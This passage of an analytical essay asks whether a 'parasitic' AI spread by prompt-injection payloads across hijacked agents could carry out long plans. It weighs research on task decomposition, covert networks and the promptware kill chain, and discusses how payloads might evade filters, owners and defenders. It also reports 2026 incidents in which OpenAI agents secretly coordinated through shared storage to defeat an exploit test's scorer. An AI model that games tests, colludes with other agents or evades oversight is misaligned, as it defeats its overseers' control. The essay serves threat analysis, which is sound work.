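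Meyerson and colleagues used fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then used that answer as input for the next move. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

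The mathematics of the voting explains why this works. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing a hundred steps from 37% to 99%. A lead of four votes gives about the same chance of completing the million-move puzzle. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step. But the agents have to vote after every small step. If each call made many moves before the vote, whole sequences would have to match, and the number of votes needed would rise exponentially with their length.

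Voting depended on mistakes being independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini got no position wrong in both. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Voting would help less with real hosts because they often make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of different models' wrong answers showed.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, a short list of disks described the whole situation, and nobody else moved the disks between calls. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight, and that some important problems may be hard to divide this way. They have since let models divide problems themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also has a known method and a single right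 answer.

### When forgetting helps

Keeping everything in one session can make a model less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

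The models got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. More errors in the record led to more errors in the next answer, even in very large models that did almost perfectly with a clean record. They call this self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

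Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer also seemed immune, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, but the results suggest that losing context is not always a handicap. A new host that receives a correct total and no history may do better than the host that produced the history.

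The same study shows that if each step succeeds with probability *p* and nothing corrects mistakes, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in reliability that looks trivial on a short test could therefore let a parasite's hosts follow a plan ten times as long.

### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much more realistic test from February 2026. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

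Every session began with no memory of the previous ones. The agents kept progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of approaches that had failed. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file with the task's name in a shared folder. Carlini used no coordinator, so each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

This is the best evidence here against the premise about a continuous mind. Each session lasted for only a small part of the project, and the agents worked out most of the details themselves. Carlini specified a few features of the design but not how to build them.

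However, he spent most of his own effort on the agents' environment, including the tests. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks.

The agents also needed Carlini when the work couldn't be split into separate tasks. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Building Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by building most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the fault was probably in those files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

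The project eventually stalled. The agents couldn't write one component within Linux's size limit, so their compiler uses GCC for that part. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such weaknesses, but repairs often broke something else.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software. Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that design and judgement matter more as AI automates coding. A C compiler has a published standard and decades of earlier examples, so the agents needed less design and judgement than they would for an unfamiliar goal.

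### The odds of finishing a 160-hour project

The benefits of dividing work depend on how quickly an agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model based on METR's time horizons, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a human one day, it has a 25% chance of finishing one that takes two days.

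An agent with a half-life of *h* hours has a 2⁻ᵗᐟʰ chance of completing a task of *t* hours. With a half-life of 16 hours, it would complete a 160-hour project (four weeks of full-time human work) about 0.1% of the time. If someone can divide the project into ten 16-hour parts, check every part perfectly, and allow up to four attempts at each, a part succeeds 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% of the time, and all ten succeed 52% of the time. A successful project would take about 17 attempts on average, compared with ten if every part succeeded on the first attempt.

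Checking more often helps further. With a perfect check after every hour and up to four attempts at each hour's work, the project would almost never fail. The agents remember no more in this case than in the others, so the improvement comes entirely from catching errors early.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| How the agents do the 160-hour project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One continuous attempt | 0.1% |
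| Ten parts, perfect checks, up to four independent attempts at each | 52% |
| 160 parts, perfect checks, up to four independent attempts at each | Over 99.9% |
| Ten parts, but each check passes one wrong result in five | 12% |
| Ten parts, but the agents always solve a third of parts, never solve a third, and have an even chance on the rest | 1.3% |
| Ten parts, but each attempt has a 3% chance of ending with an owner deleting the notes | 31% |

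The row with 1.3% uses roughly the pattern that METR found for GPT-5 on shorter tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result for METR's data as a whole. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if they were independent. The 52% figure is therefore too high for hosts that share a model, although hosts with different models might complete some of the parts that one model can't.

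Ord's half-life may also be the wrong model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Gus Hamilton's new analysis, which found that the risk of failure seemed to fall as a task went on. The shape parameter *k* of Hamilton's curve would be 1 if the risk were constant, but it was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On this curve, with the same 16-hour horizon, a single attempt at the 160-hour project would succeed about 6% of the time for an agent and 20% for a human.

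If the risk of failure falls as an agent works, short sessions would make a task more likely to fail. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* points out that each new agent would start again at the high initial risk. If *k* is 0.6, splitting a 16-hour task into 16 one-hour sessions without any checks would lower the chance of success from 50% to 12%. Under the half-life model, the split would make no difference.

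Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show whether the risk falls during a task. If some tasks are easier than others but the risk within each one never changes, agents that succeed at long tasks will mostly have had easy ones, so the curve will flatten as if the risk had fallen. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, and Zhao found no evidence in them of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk even appeared to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had estimated the human times. All of these findings rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. If the risk does rise, perhaps because errors build up as they did in Sinha and colleagues' simpler task, fresh sessions would help.

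### What a parasite would have

To come close to 52%, a parasite would need work that divides cleanly, reliable checks and time to retry. Carlini provided all three for his agents, but a parasite's hosts would have to arrange them on their own while working for someone else.

Some of a parasite's work would be easy to split across sessions. The hidden program from the company example could consist of separate functions, each with a clear description, and a host could write one without knowing about the others. Persuading the accountant to approve larger bills would be harder to split, because each message depends on how she reacted to the earlier ones and on what she has heard from colleagues since. The situation can also change between sessions, whereas the disks in the Towers of Hanoi stay where they were left.

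Checks follow the same pattern, because a host can test whether a program works but can't test whether the accountant believed an email. Several hosts could vote on whether the accountant did, but they would all judge from the same few messages and might well miss the same things. Even for software, someone has to write the tests, and Carlini's had to be nearly perfect. The models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which suggests that hosts would struggle to write tests that good, at least for unfamiliar goals.

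Retrying takes computing as well as time. In the two-week compiler project, Carlini's agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million. In the earlier example, a hundred hosts avoided attention by using only 10,000 extra tokens a day each. At that rate, they would need almost six years to process as many tokens, long enough for owners to replace every model and delete most of the notes. Much of the project's reading was probably repeated text, so a parasite that reread less could finish sooner. It could also use more hosts, or use more tokens on each host at a greater risk of discovery.

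Some actions allow no second attempt. A host can rewrite a faulty function as often as its budget permits, but it can't unsend an email that made the accountant call the security team. If a plan needed ten emails to work, each with a 50% chance and no retry, it would succeed about 0.1% of the time, the same as the undivided project.

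## Plans that no single host holds

Carlini's agents could build a compiler in short sessions partly because each new agent could read in the progress files where the project stood. A parasite's hosts may have no such files, or each may see only part of them. The premise about a continuous mind therefore depends on what holding a plan involves and whether anyone has to hold one.

A host holds a plan if the text available to it in one session is enough to work out what the group is trying to achieve, which steps remain, and how they depend on one another. It can then change the plan sensibly when a step fails. A host that has only its next task doesn't hold the plan, even if it does that task well.

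### Five ways to organise a conference

Suppose a group of helpers has to organise a two-day conference for 200 people, and each can work for only an hour before someone else takes over. They could arrange their plan in at least five ways.

1. Every helper carries a copy of the whole plan. If the caterer cancels, anyone can see what else has to change. But if the date moves, a helper with an old copy may book the wrong day.
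2. The plan sits in a shared document. Each helper reads it, does the next job and records the result. If someone deletes the document, the helpers know only about the jobs they were doing.
3. A coordinator keeps the plan and gives out single tasks, such as booking a room for 4 June. She also names a successor, who receives the plan if she falls ill.
4. Each helper has one part. One recruits speakers and passes the list to another, who books rooms and tells a third how many meals to order. Somebody may have designed this chain, but none of the helpers has seen the design.
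5. There is no plan, only local rules. If a talk has no room, book one. If a booked room has no lunch order, place one. If a speaker has two talks at once, move one of them. A programme takes shape although nobody decided what it would look like.

If hosts have full copies of the plan, share a document or follow a coordinator, at least one host holds the whole plan at some point, even if none holds it for more than an hour. A parasite organised this way has the same problems with memory and dividing work as any series of short sessions. A divided plan and local rules are the only arrangements in which no host ever holds the whole plan.

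Real groups mix these arrangements. Carlini's agents shared progress files, but each also picked the most obvious remaining problem, which is a local rule.

### A ship's crew and a termite mound

Near land, a navy crew can find its ship's position by taking bearings, the directions from the ship to landmarks. Sailors sight the landmarks and report the bearings, and a colleague draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. A sailor sighting a lighthouse doesn't need to know where the ship is going. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the navigation team as a single cognitive system and argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowledge of their members. Researchers call this distributed cognition.

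An equipment failure is better evidence than ordinary navigation that a group can do without someone who holds the plan, because senior crew may know the whole of the ordinary procedure. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigation equipment while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled on a new division of labour that looks in retrospect like the work of a good designer. Some of the changes were deliberate, but the division of mental work came about because each person adjusted to the demands they could see. Hutchins concludes that the team had reached the solution before any member knew what it was.

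The crew had advantages that a parasite's hosts would lack. They worked on one ship, for the same employer, and could soon tell whether an arrangement was working. Their knowledge also overlapped, which AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* identifies as a feature of navigation teams, citing an earlier paper by Hutchins. Letting hosts talk more might not make up for the lack of these advantages. When Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks, he found that more communication was not always better.

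Termites coordinate with much less. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* describes how workers, up to millions in a large colony, continue one another's work instead of undoing it. The shape of a growing pillar, or a chemical left by another worker, makes a termite more or less likely to drop its soil pellet there. The biologist Grassé named this stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in the environment. Biologists still disagree about exactly how it works in termites.

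Stigmergy suits workers that come and go. According to *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture*, the current state of the structure triggers the next appropriate action, so an insect can join or leave at any point. A host that starts with an empty context is in much the same position as an insect joining partway through.

But the rules have to be right already. Termites' rules evolved over a long time, and a colony can't switch to building a bridge. Rules can also misfire when workers act at the same time. If two conference helpers notice that a room has no lunch, both may order it.

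### Agents that follow one another's traces

AI agents can use one another's traces even when nobody has told them that other agents exist. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place for notes, which the prompts described as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. They stored 34 and 39, found each other's numbers and answered 1,326.

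Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, built independently. When each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, they never did. The divided plan worked, but the researchers had split it up themselves. The problem also named both halves, so each agent knew what label to look for.

When an ordinary sentence told agents running GPT-6 Astra to check their workspace again before submitting, they read another agent's entry in all 50 runs. Without that sentence, they did so in only 1 of 50, because they looked once, while the store was still empty, and didn't look again. A parasite that divided its plan among hosts would need them to return to the right place at the right time, although their owners' work might give them no reason to.

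*Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a much larger group that works mostly by local rules. About 30 agents maintained a program that applies security patches. Each agent woke on a schedule, read a shared board on GitHub, did one small task and stopped. The board was its only memory, and no agent directed the others. Over 15 days the project gained 704 new reports of problems, 95% of them written by agents, and closed 450 of them as fixed, typically within two days.

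At least 25 of those 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong. Reports exposed 22 of the 25 within a day, and most of those reports came from agents assigned to hunt for bugs. So a group without a coordinator can correct many of its own mistakes if someone has assigned some of its members to look for them.

This project still depended on people. A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged changes, though one reviewer approved 502 without ever asking for a revision, so the approvals may not have improved the work much. More importantly, the human maintainer, who understood the whole project, made all 16 changes to the local instructions that the agents followed.

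Jiang and Lysenko limit their design to tasks that fit in one proposed change and can wait an hour, and suggest that tightly connected work may need planners. They also warn that counting finished tasks can overstate progress when agents choose their own work. Hosts following a parasite's local rules could stay busy for months without getting closer to its goal, and no host would be able to tell.

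### The price of secrecy

Covert organisations divide knowledge on purpose. A courier who knows only where to leave a package can't tell the police who ordered it. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) describes a tradeoff in which spreading information widely makes an organisation more efficient but also more vulnerable to law enforcement.

Crossley explains how this trade-off affects the structure of terrorist and criminal networks. Communication in a centralised network leads back to a few hubs, so the police look for those hubs. A decentralised network hides its important members better but moves resources more slowly and distorts information that passes through many hands. It also needs more exchanges, and someone could intercept each one.

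Separate cells, with many links inside each cell and few between them, offer some of the benefits of both dense and sparse networks, but they are difficult to create. The Provisional IRA's attempts in the early 1970s often failed because members of different cells already knew each other. Shared mailboxes and repositories may likewise connect AI hosts in ways that a payload's author never intended.

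The best structure also depends on how easily outsiders can detect communication. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) assumes that every member is equally likely to be exposed. The best balance between secrecy and communication is then a star, in which everyone communicates only with one central member, if links are easy to detect, or a network in which everyone communicates with everyone if they are hard to detect. With ten members, a star has 9 links for an investigator to find, while the full network has 45.

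More secretive groups don't always last longer. In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni used data from a police investigation in Naples to simulate drug trafficking groups over five years. Some groups prioritized efficiency and others secrecy. The table shows how many were still active at the end if each group faced one identical police operation.

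| Members arrested | Efficient groups still active | Secretive groups still active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

The secretive groups did badly because they made less money. Across all the simulations, about 97% of the groups that collapsed ran out of money, often after arrests had weakened them. When secretive groups also faced fewer and later police operations in the simulations, they outlasted efficient ones at every level of arrests except 10%.

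A plan spread across hijacked agents can stall if the right information never reaches the right host, and it can lose a host when the owner cleans out the infected agent. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and each host has a 50% chance of losing its instructions before the plan is finished. A part survives if at least one of its hosts keeps the instructions. If the losses are independent, all ten parts survive about 0.1% of the time with one host per part, and about 99% of the time with ten hosts per part.

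Storing full copies on a hundred hosts would make the plan even harder to lose, but the first owner to open a host's files could read all of it. Criminals can refuse to answer questions, but an owner can read the files without the agent's cooperation.

### What the mathematics rules out

When agents share a goal but each sees only part of the situation, planning means choosing a policy for each agent, which is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) presents a proof, first published in 2000, that working out how well two or more such agents can do is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like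 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

Even tiny problems have an enormous number of possible plans. Suppose two agents each see one of two signals at every step and then choose one of two actions. Over four steps, each agent might have to act on any of 30 different sequences of signals, so it has 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible policies, and the pair has about 10¹⁸ combinations of policies. A fifth step raises this to about 10³⁷.

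The proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a planning problem. Two agents each see one position on a huge grid, and each has to name a tile for its position without knowing what the other has seen. They fail if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid pattern. To be sure of passing, they must agree in advance on a valid pattern for the entire grid, and finding out whether one exists can be extremely hard.

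Planning with incomplete information is easier for a single agent than for several, because a single agent can condense everything it has seen into one belief about the current situation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty for several agents to their lack of a common belief. If a communication channel shares every observation with all the agents, they can plan as a single agent would, and the extra difficulty disappears.

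Partial communication may not help in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. A shared store would therefore help a parasite most if its hosts recorded everything they saw. Recording everything would also use the most tokens and give an investigator the most to read.

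None of this rules out a strategy that no single host holds. The theorem concerns the worst-case difficulty of finding the best possible policies before the agents start. A parasite could settle for a plan that is good enough, and its hosts could change it as they went along. Goldman and Zilberstein also found useful classes of problems with a definite goal that algorithms can solve exactly in polynomial time. The theorem does rule out a general, efficient method of writing perfect instructions in advance for hosts that will never share what they see.

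Very simple agents face a different limit. *Playing With Population Protocols* (2009) defines a population protocol as a system in which each agent is in one of a fixed number of states, and when two agents meet, a rule determines their new states. The agents have no names and store nothing except their current state.

Such a population can still count to a fixed number. Suppose each host starts with a 1 if its owner has asked an awkward question and a 0 if not. When two hosts meet, one takes their combined total and the other drops to 0. A host whose total reaches five raises an alarm, which spreads at later meetings. The population can therefore detect five suspicious owners even though no host knows who they all are.

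*The computational power of population protocols* shows exactly what these populations can compute if any two agents can meet. They can answer yes-or-no questions about group sizes that need only addition and comparison, such as whether one group is larger than another, but they can't determine whether one group's size is the square of another's.

This limit would apply to a parasite only if its hosts exchanged a few fixed signals and wrote nothing else down. Real hosts can keep long notes and record who told them what. Schuurmans also showed that a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, and a large enough shared store gives the hosts that memory.

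### Sensible judgements that don't add up

Even hosts that share all their information can produce a plan that contradicts itself. Suppose three conference helpers agree to book a large hall only if it is affordable and enough people will come. They then vote.

| | Is it affordable? | Will enough people come? | Should we book it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First helper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second helper | Yes | No | No |
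| Third helper | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each helper's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the booking that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is especially troublesome for helpers with short sessions, because the shared notes might record all three majority verdicts. One later helper could then book the hall after reading that it is affordable and that enough people will come, and another could cancel the booking after reading that the group decided against it.

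The helpers could vote only on the two conditions and work out the decision from those, or vote only on the decision. Here the two methods give opposite answers, so someone has to choose between them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any method for deciding connected questions like these will sometimes give an incomplete or inconsistent result if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions and treats all voters and all questions alike.

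The voters in the million-move puzzle avoided the dilemma because each vote settled one move, and the next vote started from the result. A parasite could also make its decisions in a fixed order, but the outcome might then depend on which question was decided first. A coordinator could overrule the vote, but then one host would hold the plan.

### Changing the plan when someone is fighting it

A parasite's plan would face deliberate opposition, whereas a conference usually faces only accidents, such as a caterer failing to deliver. Owners would delete the parasite's notes, and companies would retrain its hosts' models. For the parasite to revise a failing plan, some host would have to notice the failure, the hosts would need a way to decide what to change, and scattered hosts would have to accept the new version.

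Failure can be hard to notice because it often produces no signal. An agent stops reporting to the parasite once its owner has cleaned it, and an agent that ignores a payload usually sends no reply. If a new filter removed a third of the hosts, the others might detect nothing unusual. In the harbour, by contrast, the missing equipment immediately changed the crew's work.

A change also takes time to spread. If every host that has the new version passes it to one other host a day, it takes at least ten days to reach a thousand hosts. Until then, some hosts follow the old plan and some the new one. This mismatch is worst for a divided plan, where a host with old instructions may hand over something that the next host can no longer use.

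Ordinary malware often solves these problems by taking fresh instructions from a central source. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) describes the equivalent for attacks on AI agents. It defines "promptware" as prompts that act like malware, and divides an attack into seven stages, from the first prompt injection to the final damage. In one stage, command and control, the attacker keeps sending new instructions to an infected agent. This is possible only if the payload persists between sessions and the agent fetches untrusted text from the internet.

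Command and control is an optional stage. Brodt and colleagues list 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and mark it in only two. The earlier one, from October 2024, used ChatGPT's memory to make it repeatedly check GitHub for new commands. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that Morris II lacked this stage, so its behaviour was fixed when its creators wrote the prompt.

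In these examples, the new instructions were to come from a human attacker, but a parasitic AI would need one of its hosts to write them, which would make that host a coordinator.

A central source is a single point of failure. Removing it stops all updates at once, and anyone who takes control of it can tell every host to stop. If defenders had a 5% chance of finding it each week, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting a year. After its removal, the hosts would still have their last instructions, so the parasite would go back to following a fixed plan.

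Crossley notes that removing a hub may not disable a criminal network, because other members can take its place. A coordinator could likewise name successors, but if the payload listed them, any owner who found the payload would have the list.

### Telling real notes from forged ones

Hosts also need to know whether an update is genuine. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the stored notes did not show who had written them. One agent saved its answer, 52, and another agent then saved its own answer, 77, under the same label. When the first agent looked again and found 77, it concluded that the stored number was wrong and submitted 52.

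Unlike that agent, which could check the sum for itself, a host that finds the note "the plan has changed, stop writing to the accountant" may have nothing to check it against. An owner who discovered the shared store could plant false notes like this one instead of deleting the store, and perhaps persuade the hosts that their job was finished. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, protected agents persuaded some infected ones to clean up their own files.

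A password in the payload would give little protection, because anyone who read the payload would learn it. Digital signatures are stronger, because the writer signs each note with a secret key and readers check it with a public key that can't create new signatures. But if every host has the secret key, an owner who inspects one host can forge notes to all the others. If only one host has it, the parasite can't issue updates once that host is gone. Hosts also have to remember to check each signature, and agents easily skip checks, as the missing sentence in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment shows.

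Hosts could instead accept a change only if many other hosts report it. But a defender could run a hundred agents that all report the same false change, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

The hosts' gullibility makes this worse. The more readily a model follows a stranger's text, the easier it is for a parasite to infect, but the less reliable it is as a host, because its owner or another parasite can also redirect it more easily.

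### Adapting without foresight

A payload can adapt to a new filter even if no host notices a problem, understands the filter, or writes a new version. Suppose there are 10,000 copies with slightly different wording, and the filter stops all but ten. If the number of surviving copies doubles each generation, there will be more than 10,000 again after ten generations, and all of them can get past the filter.

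This weakens one objection to parasites. Måløy had to rewrite his Copilot payload after Microsoft's first fix, but a population of varied payloads might already have contained a version that worked. The payloads would have to differ, though, because the filter would stop all 10,000 copies if they were identical. That conflicts with the most reliable way to protect a goal from drift, which is to copy it word for word. A parasite could keep the goal fixed and vary the rest of the text, as long as the filter didn't recognise the goal.

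As in the chain experiment, selection favours copies that spread well, whether or not they still serve the goal. Selection would improve the parasite's strategy only where a more successful strategy produced more copies, for example if money from the payments agent paid for servers that ran more hosts.

Hutchins's crew was somewhere in between. Nobody foresaw the final arrangement, but each person knew the team's purpose and could judge whether a change had helped. Hosts that understood the parasite's goal could make similar local improvements, which random changes in wording could not produce.

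Local improvement and selection would not easily produce a plan that requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Suppose a parasite would do best to stay inactive until March, when a company replaces its accounting system. A host that holds the plan can see the reason to wait. If no host holds the plan, a version that happens to wait makes no new copies in January or February, while other versions keep spreading. Few copies of that version may be left by March, unless staying quiet also keeps it from being discovered.

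## What agents achieved through shared message boards in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 came closest to a real test of a strategy spread across many limited agents. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between May and early July, agents that researchers believe were also OpenAI's used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki, to pool answers to timed tasks. In both cases, the agents communicated through shared storage that nobody had intended for that use.

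Neither group was a parasitic AI. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents and paid for their computing, and about 95% of them used the same model. Their tasks had already given them a common aim, so no outside text had to persuade them to adopt one. They also had no other work to do, whereas a parasite's hosts have to keep serving their users.

These differences made cooperation easier for the agents, so a parasite would probably struggle wherever they struggled and might not match their successes. It could have an advantage if its payload included instructions for working together, which these agents had to invent.

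### How isolated agents found one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, but they found the model unreliable and worried that it might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated.

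The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

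OpenAI's agents had built such boards before. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased an earlier board. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some were exchanging messages again. Five hours later, PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing about them. Deleting the old notes hadn't removed whatever led the agents to look for one another. A parasite couldn't recover this way, because its goal exists only in the payload, and hosts that lost every copy would have no reason to reinvent it.

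### A successor with more time

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over much of the work. It saw from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected some source code, so it didn't inspect that code again.

This handover went far better than most in Ought's relay experiment, but the two agents had the same task and probably the same model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader had so much in common. A parasite's hosts would have different models and tasks, so they would need longer messages.

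The agents on the board had already worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The successor organised hundreds of agents to find a way around this check. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work.

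The successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. A sample this small is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

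The group therefore had a leading coordinator but got most of its assignments from other agents. It combined three of the five ways to organise a conference: a shared document, coordinators and local rules. The group is weaker evidence that short sessions can replace a continuous mind, because the successor kept working from 9 July until at least 11 July and many other agents also ran for several days. A rogue AI might find few hijacked agents that would work on its plan for that long without an owner stopping them.

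### Experiments that no agent could run alone

An agent taking ExploitGym stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does. An agent called 49903 realised that, with the board, an agent near the end of its budget could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after it had stopped. Several agents tried this on 9 July and showed that it could work, but they learned little and interest faded.

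The successor read their reports and revived the project. It put three agents in charge, one after another, and told them to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Early on 11 July, a volunteer, helped by at least half a dozen other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The project had continued for nearly two days, although many of the contributing agents had stopped running.

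Volunteers often put their own tasks at risk. For example, the agents wanted to know why their computing environments sometimes reset, so one agreed to try to make its own reset. It never reported back, and after ten minutes the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Such sacrifices can benefit a group. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing its own task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group loses 0.02 expected successes and gains three. A parasite could sacrifice its hosts in the same way, and the failure of an owner's task would not directly harm it. But an owner whose agent suddenly crashes may investigate and find the payload.

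These volunteers are also the incident's closest example of conversion by outside text. ExploitGym didn't ask agents to help one another, but some gave up their own tasks after strangers messaged them urging it. One still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run. It had seen a flag that it believed would disqualify it, so it reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero. A parasite would often have to persuade a host to neglect a job that the host could easily finish, which is probably harder.

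### Notes that outlived resets and mistakes

When an agent was reset, it returned to an earlier state and lost its recent work. Messages on the board survived, and agents began saving backups of their notes there. This fits the premise that an agent keeps only what it has written down, but these notes were enough for the agents to carry on.

The board also preserved ways of working. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board was getting too crowded. Others copied it, and agents had posted about 19,500 messages in mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

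On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered something the group hadn't wanted. Agents then started digitally signing important messages. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. In the following days, new agents found the board and adopted the practice, although the investigators didn't study this later group.

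Mistakes spread through the board just as easily. After two large waves of resets, one agent predicted that a third would come after a similar interval. It convinced other agents to hurry their plans, but no resets came at the predicted time.

The mistake that wasted the most effort was believing that the scorer checked how agents obtained their flags. The successor had inherited this belief from its predecessor's notes. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check. Wijk and colleagues didn't look closely at what agents finally submitted, so some may have submitted such a flag at the end and passed without learning that they had.

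This is the clearest sign that adding agents didn't improve their judgement. They had all drawn on the same paper, nearly all ran the same model, and none could see its own score, so voting wouldn't have helped. If a rogue AI hijacked a wider variety of agents, one might be more likely to question such an assumption, but that agent would still need a way to test it.

### From a request for passwords to an attack

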